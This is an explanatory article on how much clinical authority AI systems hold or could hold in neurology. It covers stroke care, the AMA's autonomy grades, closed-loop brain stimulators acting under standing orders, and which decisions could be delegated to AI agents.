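# Clinical authority of AI systems in neurology: what can be delegated and who answers for the decision

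## How neurological decisions are made and where AI takes part

Neurologists diagnose diseases of the brain, spinal cord, nerves and muscles, treat them with drugs and devices, and estimate how a patient is likely to fare. They have used artificial intelligence (AI) for years, mostly to detect suspicious patterns in brain scans and in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Newer language systems write up consultations, summarise records and suggest diagnoses. Nearly all of these uses are decision support, in which the AI output informs a clinician, who then decides. Clinical authority is the power to make a decision about a patient that takes effect without anyone else's approval. Whether an AI system should ever hold it depends on the kind of decision and on how clinicians reach that decision today.

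Most of the examples come from five conditions. A stroke damages part of the brain when a clot blocks an artery (an ischaemic stroke, the more common kind) or a vessel bursts. The typical decisions are whether to dissolve the clot with a drug (thrombolysis), which carries a risk of brain haemorrhage, and whether to remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy). Epilepsy is a tendency to have repeated seizures, which arise from abnormal electrical discharges in the brain. The neurologist has to judge whether an attack was an epileptic seizure, often using an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and then whether to start, change or stop a drug.

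Parkinson's disease slowly destroys nerve cells that help control movement, leaving people slow, stiff and often shaky. For years, their doctors adjust drug doses and, in some patients, the settings of an implanted brain stimulator. Dementia is a lasting decline in memory and thinking that disrupts daily life. The doctor must work out which disease is causing it, most often Alzheimer's, and increasingly whether an antibody drug is worth the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. A patient in a coma cannot be woken, and the most serious decision is whether to continue life support, which depends on a forecast of recovery.

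### Four kinds of system

An image or signal classifier sorts one kind of data into categories, such as whether an artery is blocked or open, or whether an EEG contains a spike. Practical Neurology's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Neurology* describes classifiers that find blocked arteries on CT scans, measure the shrinkage of brain regions in dementia, and detect small epilepsy-causing malformations that human readers often miss. Because such a tool does one narrow job and always gives the same output for the same input, testers can compare its results with verified answers and learn where it tends to fail. It uses only the scan or recording, so its output doesn't account for other facts about the patient, such as whether they take a blood thinner.

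A large language model is trained on enormous collections of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It can give different answers to the same question, and some will be hallucinations, which are false statements in fluent, confident prose. Neurologists mostly encounter these models as ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note.

Specialists disagree about whether to trust general-purpose or medical models more. Practical Neurology's *Medical-Legal Issues Related to the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 11 models on seven medical tasks, in which general-purpose models answered without hallucinating at a median rate of 76.6%, compared with 51.3% for medical models. Wunsch and Hier (2026), in *Large language models for neurology*, say specialised models hallucinate less, but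 their evidence is weaker because the work they cite tested one neurology model on five published cases. Newer models have since overtaken those in both comparisons.

An AI agent plans several steps and acts through tools, for example by placing an order or writing to a record. It often has a language model at its core. A model that only drafts a clinic note is a scribe, but it becomes an agent if the surrounding system also lets it file the note, order the follow-up scan and message the patient. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any system that works in loops, calls on outside tools, keeps a memory between steps or divides work among several modules. Even with this definition, the 223 studies it reviewed came largely from benchmarks and controlled tests. In August 2026, Practical Neurology described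 agents as still "on the horizon" in neurology clinics.

In closed-loop stimulation, implanted electrodes record brain signals, and the device starts or adjusts stimulation by itself in response. In epilepsy, it may send a short burst of pulses when it detects the beginnings of a seizure; in Parkinson's disease, it may raise or lower the current as the signals change. A clinician programs the limits in advance, but these devices already act on the brain without anyone approving the individual pulses, even though their detection rules can be far simpler than a language model.

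### A stroke at night

The patient in this example is invented, but her route through the first few hours of care is ordinary. At 9:30 p.m., a 71-year-old woman is talking with her husband. An hour later, he finds her slumped in her chair with a limp right arm and garbled speech. At 11:15 p.m., an ambulance brings her to a small hospital that has a CT scanner and an emergency physician but no neurologist.

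The current US guideline, *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), covers patients with a suspected large-vessel occlusion, a blocked major brain artery. It reports that where local hospitals are proficient at thrombolysis and onward transfer, taking these patients straight to a big centre 45 to 60 minutes away did not improve their outcomes at three months.

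People gather nearly all of the information. The paramedics ask the husband when he last saw her well. A nurse measures her blood pressure and blood sugar, the physician asks about blood thinners and tests her strength, speech and vision, and a radiographer takes the scans. A language model can turn the conversation into a note or summarize her old records. Mistakes at this stage can affect later decisions. A model may add a symptom that nobody reported, and a wrong time of onset would be worse, because the treatment window is counted from that time.

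A radiologist then reads the scans, perhaps from home at that hour, and an image classifier may analyse them first. *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*, a 2026 review, describes three commercial platforms (Brainomix e-Stroke, RAPID and Viz.ai) that many stroke centres have built into routine care. Within minutes, such software can score early damage, flag bleeding, and estimate how much tissue has died and how much doctors could still save. Its sensitivity varies between patient populations.

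The hospital asks a neurologist on a video link (telestroke) for a recommendation. She questions the husband, watches the nurse lift the patient's arms, looks at the images and advises for or against thrombolysis. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in TeleStroke*, a 2020 overview, cites evidence that this kind of assessment diagnoses acute stroke as accurately as a bedside one. The previous US guideline, from 2018, had already accepted the method. *American Heart Association/American Stroke Association Deletes Sections from 2018 Stroke Guidelines* lists the guideline's judgement that thrombolysis under telestroke guidance may be as safe and as beneficial as at a stroke centre.

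Her advice depends on more than the scan. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026), a ten-point summary of the current guideline, recommends rapid thrombolysis within 4.5 hours of onset for eligible patients with disabling deficits, whatever their score on the standard severity scale. For deficits that are not disabling, trials have not shown a benefit from thrombolysis, and the guideline recommends two drugs that stop platelets from clumping instead. Decision support can match a patient's data against these criteria, and researchers have tested a language model on this task. But somebody has to ask this particular woman what she does with her clumsy hand to judge whether the deficit is disabling for her.

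The emergency physician then decides, on the neurologist's advice and with consent from the patient or her husband if either can give it. In ordinary practice, AI contributes nothing to this decision beyond the information it has already supplied. The guideline by Prabhakaran and colleagues does not determine the decision either, since its preamble describes recommendations that suit most circumstances and should not replace clinical judgement.

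Several people carry out the decision. A nurse injects the drug. The scan has also shown a large-vessel occlusion, so the physician arranges a transfer to a hospital that performs thrombectomy, where a specialist will thread a catheter up to the clot. Triage platforms can already alert the stroke team in real time. An AI agent could also request the ambulance, send the images ahead, place the drug order and record the time of the injection. A duplicate drug order could kill the patient, which makes it a far more serious error than a duplicate message to the receiving hospital.

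Follow-up begins within minutes and goes on for months. Nurses watch for bleeding and manage her blood pressure. Lowering it too far can do harm, so the guideline advises against bringing systolic pressure below 140 after thrombectomy, even when the artery has reopened completely. Therapists start rehabilitation. Meglio (2026) reported in *AHA/ASA Issue New Guideline for Adult Stroke Rehabilitation and Recovery* that two US heart and stroke associations published a new rehabilitation guideline in August 2026, the first since 2016.

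A language model may draft her discharge letter. Once she is home, a smartwatch may monitor her for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of another stroke. The American Academy of Neurology, the US professional society for neurologists, addressed such devices in March. According to Infobae's *Expertos opinan sobre los dispositivos digitales de salud para la salud neurológica* (2026), the Academy insists that an alert is not a diagnosis and should be followed by a clinical examination. It also warns of both false reassurance and false alarms. Closed-loop stimulation would not be part of her care unless the damaged tissue later causes epilepsy that drugs fail to control.

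### What makes neurology a hard case

Brain tissue without blood starts to die within minutes, and the brain replaces very little of what it loses. Delay therefore causes harm in stroke that it doesn't cause in a memory clinic, where a doctor can take a day to think about the result, order another test and ask a colleague. In stroke, the time a person spends checking an AI output adds to the delay. Rushing can also cause harm, since the damage from a haemorrhage after thrombolysis may be just as permanent as the damage from the stroke.

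Diagnosis also depends heavily on what the patient reports and what the examiner finds. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a 2026 systematic review, cites this dependence on detailed description as one reason neurology is so demanding for language models. Wunsch and Hier argue that no current AI system can replace the neurologist's own examination, because a model can reason only about what someone has recorded.

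In one experiment in their review, researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, written symptom descriptions from 41 patients. Of these, 16 had epilepsy and 25 had functional seizures, which resemble epileptic ones but lack the abnormal discharge. The model reached a balanced accuracy of 57% (guessing would give 50%), and 64% after seeing one worked example. Three experienced neurologists averaged 71%. On the 18 cases that all three neurologists diagnosed correctly, GPT-4 reached 81%. The sample is small and today's models are much stronger, but even the experienced neurologists did poorly when they had only the text.

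The illness can also impair the patient's judgement. A stroke may take away speech, or the awareness that an arm no longer moves. Dementia erodes the ability to weigh a choice, and coma removes it. Patients are therefore often unable to object to a mistaken plan. Even without AI, consent in acute stroke is difficult enough that the Academy has had a separate statement on it since 2022, listed among its *Position Statements*.

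Neurologists are also in short supply. Adys Mendizabal, a neurologist quoted in UCLA Health's *AI's double-edged impact on neurological care*, argues that AI could help doctors in underserved areas recognise neurological disease months earlier. She and her co-authors also warn that systems trained on data in which some groups hardly appear could widen the gaps in care. The small hospital in the stroke case has the most to gain from a good classifier, but it also has the fewest people able to notice a bad reading.

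### How many clinicians use AI

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on AI use named at least one use. Another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The association, the largest US doctors' organisation, combined the two groups as "awareness or use" but announced in March 2026 that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices (American Medical Association, 2026).

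| Use in the physician's own practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of the growth in physicians' use of AI is in reading and writing tasks, and only about one physician in six reports using it to help with diagnosis. The figures are self-reported, and the Association does not show neurologists separately. It also expanded its list of uses from 15 to 17 between the two surveys.

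At the Academy's annual meeting on 18 April 2026, the moderator of a session on AI asked the neurologists in the audience which AI tools they used in practice. *How AI is transforming neurology* (Basile, 2026) reports that 63% answered AI scribes, 20% an imaging tool, 3% decision-support alerts in the medical record, and 13% nothing. It doesn't give the number of voters, and people who chose to attend a session on AI are unlikely to be representative of neurologists. The answers add up to 99%, which suggests that each person could choose only one. If so, the poll undercounts imaging tools, because a neurologist who used both a scribe and a stroke classifier would have had to pick one. The poll matches the larger survey in one respect, since both found that AI was used more for paperwork than for diagnosis.

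### What the Academy advises

The Academy's main document on language models dates from 2024. Wunsch and Hier call it a position statement and summarise its stance as hopeful but disciplined: the models are powerful but immature, and they need oversight, open validation and ethical governance. The Academy lists it under *Emerging Issues in Neurology*, a series in which an expert panel offers guidance on a new subject within six to twelve months. The Academy's clinical practice guidelines take four to seven years, so the 2024 document carries less weight than a guideline would.

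On its *Artificial Intelligence Resources* page, as of September 2025, the Academy advises practices to define the problem a language model is meant to solve, learn its limitations, consider the barriers to safe use and check compliance with privacy law. It also suggests a silent pilot, in which a practice measures a tool's accuracy, and any drift over time, before using it. In November 2025, a companion page, *Artificial Intelligence in Practice*, more bluntly described generative AI, which includes language models, as "not generally validated for practical use". The technology has developed rapidly in the ten months since then, and by the April poll most of the neurologists in the room were using scribes despite that warning.

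The Academy has endorsed the American Medical Association's 2023 principles for AI. Practical Neurology describes the association's policy as requiring AI to remain an assistive tool and the treating clinician to be accountable. James Bateman, the neurologist who moderated the April session, said in Pharmacy Times' *How to Use AI Tools in Neurology Without Compromising Clinical Judgment* (2026) that everyone he knew favoured keeping a clinician in the loop, and that the Academy has an AI governance group. Neither of the Academy's two web pages sets conditions under which an AI system could act on a patient without a clinician's approval.

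## What clinical authority means and how autonomy is graded

In the night-time stroke case, the emergency physician held clinical authority over thrombolysis because the physician's order took effect without anyone else's approval. The neurologist on the video link knew more about stroke, and the physician would probably have followed her advice, but the drug could be given only on the physician's order. The patient also had some authority, because a competent adult's refusal of treatment takes effect whether or not the doctors agree.

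Clinical authority applies to particular decisions. A trainee may be free to order a brain scan but still need a consultant's agreement to send the patient home. The same is true of software, so it makes little sense to ask whether an AI system has authority without naming the decision.

### Capability, influence and accountability

Capability is being able to do a task well, and software can have it without any authority. *From promise to practice* (Shahrizaila and Brinkmann, 2026) reviews AI tools for recordings of brain, nerve and muscle activity. One of these products sorts whole EEGs into normal and abnormal and matched experts' accuracy in validation tests, but a doctor still answers for the report. It is also common to have authority without much capability. For example, an emergency physician who sees few strokes has full authority to order thrombolysis at night. High accuracy is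 only a reason to consider giving a system authority.

Influence means shaping what other people decide. Suppose a radiologist has twelve unread scans, and triage software moves one with a suspected large-vessel occlusion to the top of the list. The software has only influence over the diagnosis, because the radiologist will read all twelve scans before any treatment starts. But it has authority over the order of the queue, because the new order takes effect without anyone's approval. That order can harm a patient whose occlusion the software missed, who now waits longer while brain tissue dies. People can easily overlook this authority if they look for authority only where somebody signs a report or prescribes a drug.

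Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept its consequences. Shahrizaila and Brinkmann hold that physicians remain accountable for medical decisions whether or not they used AI. Hospitals already separate accountability from authority when a consultant answers for a trainee's choices, including some the consultant never saw. This is reasonable as long as the consultant chose what to delegate and could have intervened, but it is hard to defend when the accountable person could do neither.

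### The grades in the billing codes

US doctors and hospitals bill insurers with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a code set that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. *CPT Appendix S*, which the CPT editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts clinical software into three grades according to its output and that output's role in care.

Assistive software presents clinically relevant data without turning them into a score, index or category, and a physician has to interpret them. Augmentative software derives such a measure, which must do more than sum, average or measure the input. The measure should match one that clinicians already use or, if it is new, have a demonstrated effect on how they manage patients. Autonomous software works without a physician taking part at the time. It derives the measure and then makes a definitive diagnosis or recommends a specific action, and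 some autonomous software also starts the action. The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels.

| Grade | What the software does | What the clinician does | Illustration from neurology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Presents relevant data | Interprets and reports them | Marks a stretch of EEG as suggestive of a seizure |
| Augmentative | Derives a score, index or category | Uses it in managing the patient | Scores early stroke damage on a CT scan |
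| Autonomous, Level I | Recommends a diagnosis or action | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | Recommends thrombectomy |
| Autonomous, Level II | Gives notice of an action, then proceeds | Can cancel it beforehand | Books a follow-up scan unless the neurologist cancels it |
| Autonomous, Level III | Starts actions and continues them | Reviews results and can intervene | Adjusts a brain stimulator |

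The illustrations in the last column are examples, not AMA's classifications.

The levels differ in what happens if the clinician does nothing. At Level I, the patient gets no treatment. At Level II, the system's action goes ahead, and at Level III it is already under way. Under the definition of clinical authority, a Level I system has no authority over treatment, even though the AMA calls it autonomous.

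This has already caused confusion. According to the National Law Review, the code set's example of an autonomous service is an analysis of retinal images, which it places at Level I. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist whose company makes a tool for diagnosing diabetic eye disease from such images, described autonomous AI differently at a 2024 workshop. In his table, which appears in the National Academies' *Impact of AI in Medical and Clinical Environments* (2024), the computer makes the medical decision "without human oversight" and its creator bears the liability. Both descriptions can be true, because his covers the diagnosis and the AMA's Level I covers what a physician does with it. But a hospital that bought the tool on his description might wrongly conclude that nobody needs to follow up the result.

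The boundaries between the grades are also unstable. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that applicants and reviewers wanted clearer boundaries, particularly between assistive and augmentative. The panel has accepted 43 codes under the taxonomy, compared with a single AI code when it was introduced in 2021, but its use of terms has still changed. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) gave a "likelihood of pathophysiology" as an example of an autonomous conclusion, whereas the 2026 version lists "likelihood of" among the phrases typical of assistive software, at the other end of the scale. An EEG tool that labels a recording abnormal would also be hard to place. The label is a category, which suggests augmentative, but a small clinic without an EEG specialist might treat it as the diagnosis.

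The levels in Appendix S don't depend on how serious the consequences of an action could be. A system that started thrombolysis by itself would be Level III, and so would one that adjusted a stimulator by a fraction of a milliampere. Level II requires a "reasonable opportunity" to cancel an action, but the AMA doesn't say how long that is, and enough time for a neurologist in clinic could be too little for an emergency physician in the middle of a resuscitation.

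A grade also does not amount to permission. The National Law Review says that billing is separate from clearance by the US device regulator, and that other rules may still require human oversight of a service billed as autonomous. It also reports that nurses object to a billing proposal the AMA is considering because it would pay only for the software's contribution, even though somebody has to respond to the software's alerts and carry out its recommendations.

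Shahrizaila and Brinkmann offer a different spectrum for the EEG laboratory, with predictive, generative, assistive and autonomous AI. The first two terms describe what an algorithm produces, and the last two describe how much a human can intervene. A system that drafts EEG reports for a doctor to correct would therefore be both generative and assistive. Their definition of autonomous is stricter than the AMA's because it requires the system to determine the clinical outcome without human intervention. They see a possible use for such systems where no expert is available.

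### Approval before and supervision after

If a system needs approval before each action, it can act only after a clinician has seen and agreed to what it proposes. The clinician can then stop a bad action before it reaches the patient, if they have the time and information to recognise it. If a system is supervised afterwards, it acts and a clinician reviews the results later, either case by case or as a pattern over days or weeks. An error may then harm the patient before anyone sees it, but the system can act when no clinician is available.

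Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease through implanted electrodes, can work under either arrangement. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a biomedical engineer who described software that suggests stimulator settings and cuts a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. With adaptive stimulation, the device itself changes the current throughout the day, and the clinician looks at the record at a later visit.

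Autonomy can also vary by case. Xu and colleagues describe an agent for searching health records that estimates its own confidence and abstains when that confidence is low. If such a system acted alone on high-confidence cases and left the rest to a clinician, people would have less to approve. The danger would be confident mistakes, because no one would see them before the system acted.

A hospital can easily write a policy that specifies when a clinician must review an AI system's proposals. Such a policy does not ensure that the review is careful, since a doctor could approve forty proposals in ten minutes and still comply. It also does not cover what the system did before the review, such as selecting which facts from the record to show the clinician.

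### Recommending, authorising and executing

Most clinical actions involve someone who recommends, someone who authorises and someone who executes. In the stroke case, the neurologist recommended thrombolysis, the emergency physician authorised it and a nurse injected the drug. Each had a chance to notice a mistake. The nurse, for example, could have refused to inject a dose that was plainly wrong for the patient's weight.

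An AI system can take over any of these steps without the others. A model that reads a scan and suggests thrombectomy only recommends. If an agent sends the images ahead after a physician orders the transfer, it only executes. Clinical authority is the power to authorise an action, so a system that both recommends and executes has none as long as a person authorises each action before the system carries it out.

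At AMA's Level I, the software recommends and a human authorises. At Level II, the action proceeds unless someone cancels it, so silence counts as authorisation. At Level III, the software recommends and executes, and the only human authorisation is what the clinician gave when setting it up. An agent that runs all three steps together also removes the pauses in which a colleague might have spotted an error, and measuring its accuracy at any one step would not reveal that loss.

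Separating the steps shows who has the formal power to approve a treatment, but it shows less about options that were never raised. If a model summarises a patient's records and omits an earlier brain haemorrhage, the neurologist may recommend thrombolysis, the physician authorise it and the nurse inject it, each acting correctly on the information they have.

### Agents that rarely act alone

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use healthcare AI, for 45 to 60 minutes each, between August and December 2025. They found near-total human oversight of AI agents, which companies often market to hospitals as capable of clinical reasoning on their own. Nearly every participant said current systems needed this oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one doctoral researcher called the systems "0% autonomous".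 Agents were used for drafting notes, billing, scheduling and requesting insurers' approval, where mistakes seemed less likely to hurt anyone.

Participants said that clinicians want to check the systems' work because clinicians remain legally responsible for the outcome. They also said the systems can be inconsistent. A professor of medicine described asking a group of cooperating agents which clinical trials a patient could join and getting four trials one time and none another. Others doubted that anyone knew how to test such a system once people stopped checking it.

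The interviewees disagreed on what an agent was. Developers tended to mean software that plans, remembers and uses tools, while people closer to the clinic tended to mean an automated workflow with fixed steps. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this vagueness affects accountability because developers can say they supplied only a tool, hospitals can point to the seller's promises, and the clinician is left with the liability.

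Twenty interviews can't establish what happens in every hospital. The researchers recruited some participants through referrals from others, and they list only two as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The work is a preprint about a fast-changing field, and its interviews ended before 2026. Its statement that fully autonomous systems "do not exist" in clinical settings is also too strong, because implanted stimulators were already acting on patients' brains without waiting for approval. The participants mostly seem to have had language-model agents in mind, and their account of those agents fits Xu and colleagues' finding that research has mostly stayed in benchmarks and controlled tests.

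### A stimulator that responds to the brain's signals

Responsive neurostimulation treats adults with epilepsy whose seizures start in one or two known places in the brain and continue despite at least two drugs. The US company NeuroPace sells it as the RNS System. A surgeon fits a stimulator into the skull and places one or two leads where the seizures begin. Sun and Morrell, who both worked for NeuroPace, explain how the system works in *Closed-loop Neurostimulation* (2014).

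The device records electrical activity through the leads continuously and checks it with up to three simple detection tools. One looks for spikes and rhythms in a chosen range of frequencies, and another measures the overall energy of the signal. The third measures line length, the average absolute difference between one sample of the signal and the next. For samples x₁ to xₙ, that is:

L = (|x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

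A signal that becomes larger or faster has a greater line length. The device compares a recent window lasting 128 milliseconds to 4 seconds with a background window lasting 4 seconds to 16 minutes, and it detects an event when the recent value crosses a threshold based on the background. For example, if the physician sets the threshold at 150% of background and the background value is 10, the device detects an event when the recent value passes 15.

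When the device detects an event, it sends a burst of electrical pulses through the electrodes. The physician has already chosen the detection tools and their sensitivity, which electrodes to use, and the strength, width and frequency of the pulses. Typical bursts last 100 to 200 milliseconds. Most patients receive 600 to 2,000 responses a day, which add up to less than five minutes of stimulation. The device stores samples of the recordings for the physician to review, and patients can hold a magnet over the device to mark a seizure.

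Sun and Morrell state that the device can neither predict a seizure nor tell whether the patient is having one, and that nobody can know which of the detected patterns would have developed into one. They conclude that false positives are irrelevant to this treatment. That conclusion favors the manufacturer, but it also follows from how doctors use the device. Piper and Tisdall (2026), in *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, report that doctors at first programmed it to stop seizures from spreading, but now generally program it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures, so that it stimulates the brain's seizure network often and over a long period.

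In the main trial, investigators implanted the device in 191 adults and randomly assigned 97 to active stimulation and 94 to none. For 12 weeks, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was in which group. Over that period, seizures fell by 37.9% with stimulation and by 17.3% without it. But *Epilepsy and Neuromodulation*, a review of randomised trials, notes that the share of responders, usually defined as patients whose seizures fall by at least half, did not differ between the groups.

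Once everyone could receive stimulation, the median reduction in seizures reached 44% at one year and 53% at two. *Responsive Neurostimulation for Seizure Control* gives 75% at nine years. There was no control group for any of these later figures. Piper and Tisdall warn that during the long follow-up of a similar trial, which tested a stimulator that runs on a fixed schedule, patients dropped out, changed drugs and may have tired of keeping seizure diaries. Each of these could make a treatment look better than it is.

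The trial compared stimulation with no stimulation, so it doesn't show whether stimulation timed by the device works better than stimulation on a fixed schedule. Piper and Tisdall describe a trial of scheduled stimulation that found a median reduction of 40.4%, against 14.5% in its control group. The two results can't be compared directly because the trials stimulated different parts of the brain in different groups of patients. Piper and Tisdall suggest that frequent responsive stimulation may have a similar effect to scheduled stimulation.

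### Adaptive stimulation in Parkinson's disease

Conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease delivers a constant current, although symptoms vary through the day as each dose of medicine takes effect and wears off. Adaptive stimulation follows these changes by tracking a beta-band rhythm, roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, produced by groups of nerve cells deep in the brain. This rhythm tends to strengthen as slowness and stiffness return. In *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024) describe how doctors programmed the device for ADAPT-PD, the largest trial of the method so far. Several of these researchers worked for Medtronic, which makes the device.

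The clinician finds the patient's strongest rhythm between 8 and 30 cycles per second, and the device measures its strength in a narrow band around that frequency. In single-threshold mode, the current rises to an upper limit within 250 milliseconds when the rhythm stays above a set level, and drops towards a lower limit when the rhythm falls below it. In dual-threshold mode, the current rises slowly when the rhythm is above an upper threshold, falls slowly when the rhythm is below a lower one, and holds steady in between. By default, the rise takes 2.5 minutes and the fall takes 5 minutes.

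The clinician sets these limits by examining the patient. The upper limit, set when the medicine has worn off, is the highest safe current that controls symptoms with minimal side effects. The lower limit, set while the medicine is working, is the weakest current that still controls them. The clinician also sets the thresholds and the speed of change, then spends up to two months refining them. In earlier studies the device could reduce the current to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes came back, so ADAPT-PD's investigators gave every patient an individual minimum. They also told participants to pause the adaptive mode and return to their old constant settings whenever they felt it wasn't working well.

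*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main results. The trial enrolled 68 people in the United States, Canada and Europe who were already stable on constant stimulation. The investigators tested dual-threshold mode in 40 participants and single-threshold mode in 35. Participants who tolerated both modes used each for 30 days in random order, without knowing which was which. They kept a diary of their good hours, when their symptoms were well controlled and they had no troublesome involuntary movements.

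A participant met the goal if these good hours fell by less than two hours a day compared with constant stimulation. In dual-threshold mode 91% met it, and in single-threshold mode 79% did, above the 50% that the trial required. However, the investigators chose the two-hour margin after the fact. All but one of the side effects of stimulation resolved while doctors were still adjusting the settings, and the device caused no serious harm during the ten-month follow-up.

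The result shows that most people who could use adaptive stimulation did not do much worse on it, not that they did better. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) tally the individual outcomes in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. In dual-threshold mode, 22 participants had more good hours than on constant stimulation and 13 had fewer. In single-threshold mode, 13 had more and 16 had fewer. They also point out that about a third of those enrolled never reached the comparison, because they couldn't tolerate the adaptive mode or their brain signal was inadequate. Everyone knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation, so expectations may have affected the diaries.

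Some participants preferred an adaptive mode even though it gave them fewer good hours. They may have valued something the diary didn't measure, such as steadier symptoms. A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, followed eight patients who also knew which mode they were using. As a group they reported better well-being on adaptive stimulation, and six chose to keep it. The investigators had to deal with interference that made the device adapt wrongly. Koeglsperger and colleagues explain that heartbeats and body movements can contaminate the signal and make the current rise or fall unnecessarily.

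### Authority under a standing order

These devices hold clinical authority because each change of current takes effect without anyone's approval. In Appendix S they come closest to Level III, where the software acts until someone intervenes and a physician reviews how well the treatment is working over many actions. A clinician could not practically approve every burst. At five seconds per approval, this would take between 50 minutes and almost three hours a day for a single epilepsy patient, and the approvals would come too late to be of use.

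The clinician instead gives a standing order, which is written permission to act within set limits without asking each time. A nurse on an epilepsy ward, for example, can already give a rescue drug when a seizure passes five minutes, because a neurologist has signed an order that names the drug, the dose and the trigger. A stimulator's settings serve as a standing order too. They fix the signal that triggers an action, the kind of action and its upper and lower limits. The device can't change these settings, choose where to stimulate or adjust the patient's medicines.

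Its authority consists of many small acts, each of which ends or can be undone within seconds or minutes. An unnecessary burst in response to a harmless spike lasts a fifth of a second. If the current drops too low in a patient with Parkinson's disease, the stiffness returns, and the patient notices and can switch back to the constant settings. That safeguard depends on the patient noticing. Koeglsperger and colleagues raise the concern that automatic stimulation could affect mood or thinking, and the patient may not notice such a change if it is gradual.

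The combined effect of thousands of bursts may also be harder to undo than that of any single one. If the improvement in epilepsy over several years is real, it suggests that repeated stimulation gradually changes the brain. A clinician who signs the standing order therefore has to judge the long-term treatment as well as the individual burst. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend that doctors periodically recheck the thresholds in the order, because the brain signal drifts with medication, disease progression and the stimulation itself. In their view, the work shifts from repeated manual adjustment towards continuing supervision. They advise staying with constant stimulation if there is no reliable signal.

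Closed-loop devices can also take over authority that a patient used to exercise. Sun and Morrell describe a spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain that senses whether the patient is standing or lying down and adjusts the current to match. Patients with older models did this themselves with a remote control, within limits set by a clinician. In a trial of 79 patients, 86.5% got better pain relief without losing convenience, or more convenience without losing relief. Many people would gladly give up this kind of authority, though they should still be able to take it back.

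### If an agent adjusted medicines in the same way

Suppose a neurologist gave an AI agent a standing order to adjust a patient's epilepsy or Parkinson's drugs within an agreed range. The agent could have upper and lower limits and a record of every change, as the stimulator does, but it would lack much of what makes the stimulator's authority tolerable.

A stimulator can stop at once, but a swallowed drug may remain in the body for hours or days, so returning to the previous dose is a slower remedy than returning to constant stimulation. Lowering the dose can also be unsafe, since abruptly withdrawing an epilepsy drug can provoke seizures. Drugs also act throughout the body and interact with one another, so the agent would need information about the patient's kidneys, pregnancy plans and other prescriptions, whereas the stimulator needs only a signal from the place where it acts.

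The agent would usually lack a reliable signal as well. Software can already help with insulin doses, which AMA lists among the fields with AI billing codes, and a sensor can measure blood glucose continuously. For epilepsy drugs, the nearest equivalent is often the seizure diary. Piper and Tisdall explain that diaries miss seizures that happen during sleep or without awareness, and that families tire of keeping them. If an agent lowered a dose after three weeks with no recorded seizures, the record might be empty only because nobody had filled in the diary. Wearable sensors could give a better signal for movement in Parkinson's disease, but they would reveal little about side effects such as hallucinations.

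A language-model agent would also be less predictable than a threshold. The stimulator applies the same comparison every time, so a clinician can examine the rule and test it before the patient goes home. An agent that reads messages and records can respond differently to the same facts or omit an important detail. A digital health researcher interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues said that a missing milligram amount, for example, would be "immediately dangerous".

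Finally, a stimulator is allowed to act without approval because it must respond quickly, but medication changes don't need that speed. Neurologists usually change a dose every few weeks or months, so taking a few minutes to approve each change would rarely cause a delay that matters. Letting an agent change a dose before a neurologist approves it would need a different justification, such as a patient who cannot get an appointment.

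## Which neurological decisions can be delegated

A brain stimulator can already adjust itself within set limits, but an AI agent would be a poor choice to adjust epilepsy drugs on its own. The difference lies in the decisions themselves and has little to do with the software's ability. The features that separate these two decisions help to show which others in neurology can be delegated.

Delegation means giving someone or something else a task with defined limits while remaining answerable for the decision to give it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical software: informing, advising, preparing an action for a person to confirm, acting alone within bounds, and managing care adaptively. In this scheme, delegation begins when the software may act without a person authorising that particular case.

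Liu and Liu assign an autonomy level to each combination of task and action in a hospital's workflow, so one product can have several levels. An EEG tool might page a nurse on its own but need a neurologist's signature before its report enters the record. They regard greater autonomy as optional, since advice or confirmed action may remain the right level for some tasks. Their scheme is a proposal, and they say their worked examples don't establish that any delegated action is safe.

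### Six features of a decision

**Severity of harm.** A hospital should judge a task by its worst plausible mistake. An agent that books appointments causes a nuisance if it schedules a migraine patient's follow-up on the wrong day, but it could cause a death if it offers a routine slot in six weeks to a man who wrote that the worst headache of his life had started within seconds. Such a headache can mean that an artery in the brain has burst. The hospital can often make a task safer by narrowing it. If every message about a sudden headache goes straight to a nurse, the remaining bookings are much easier to delegate.

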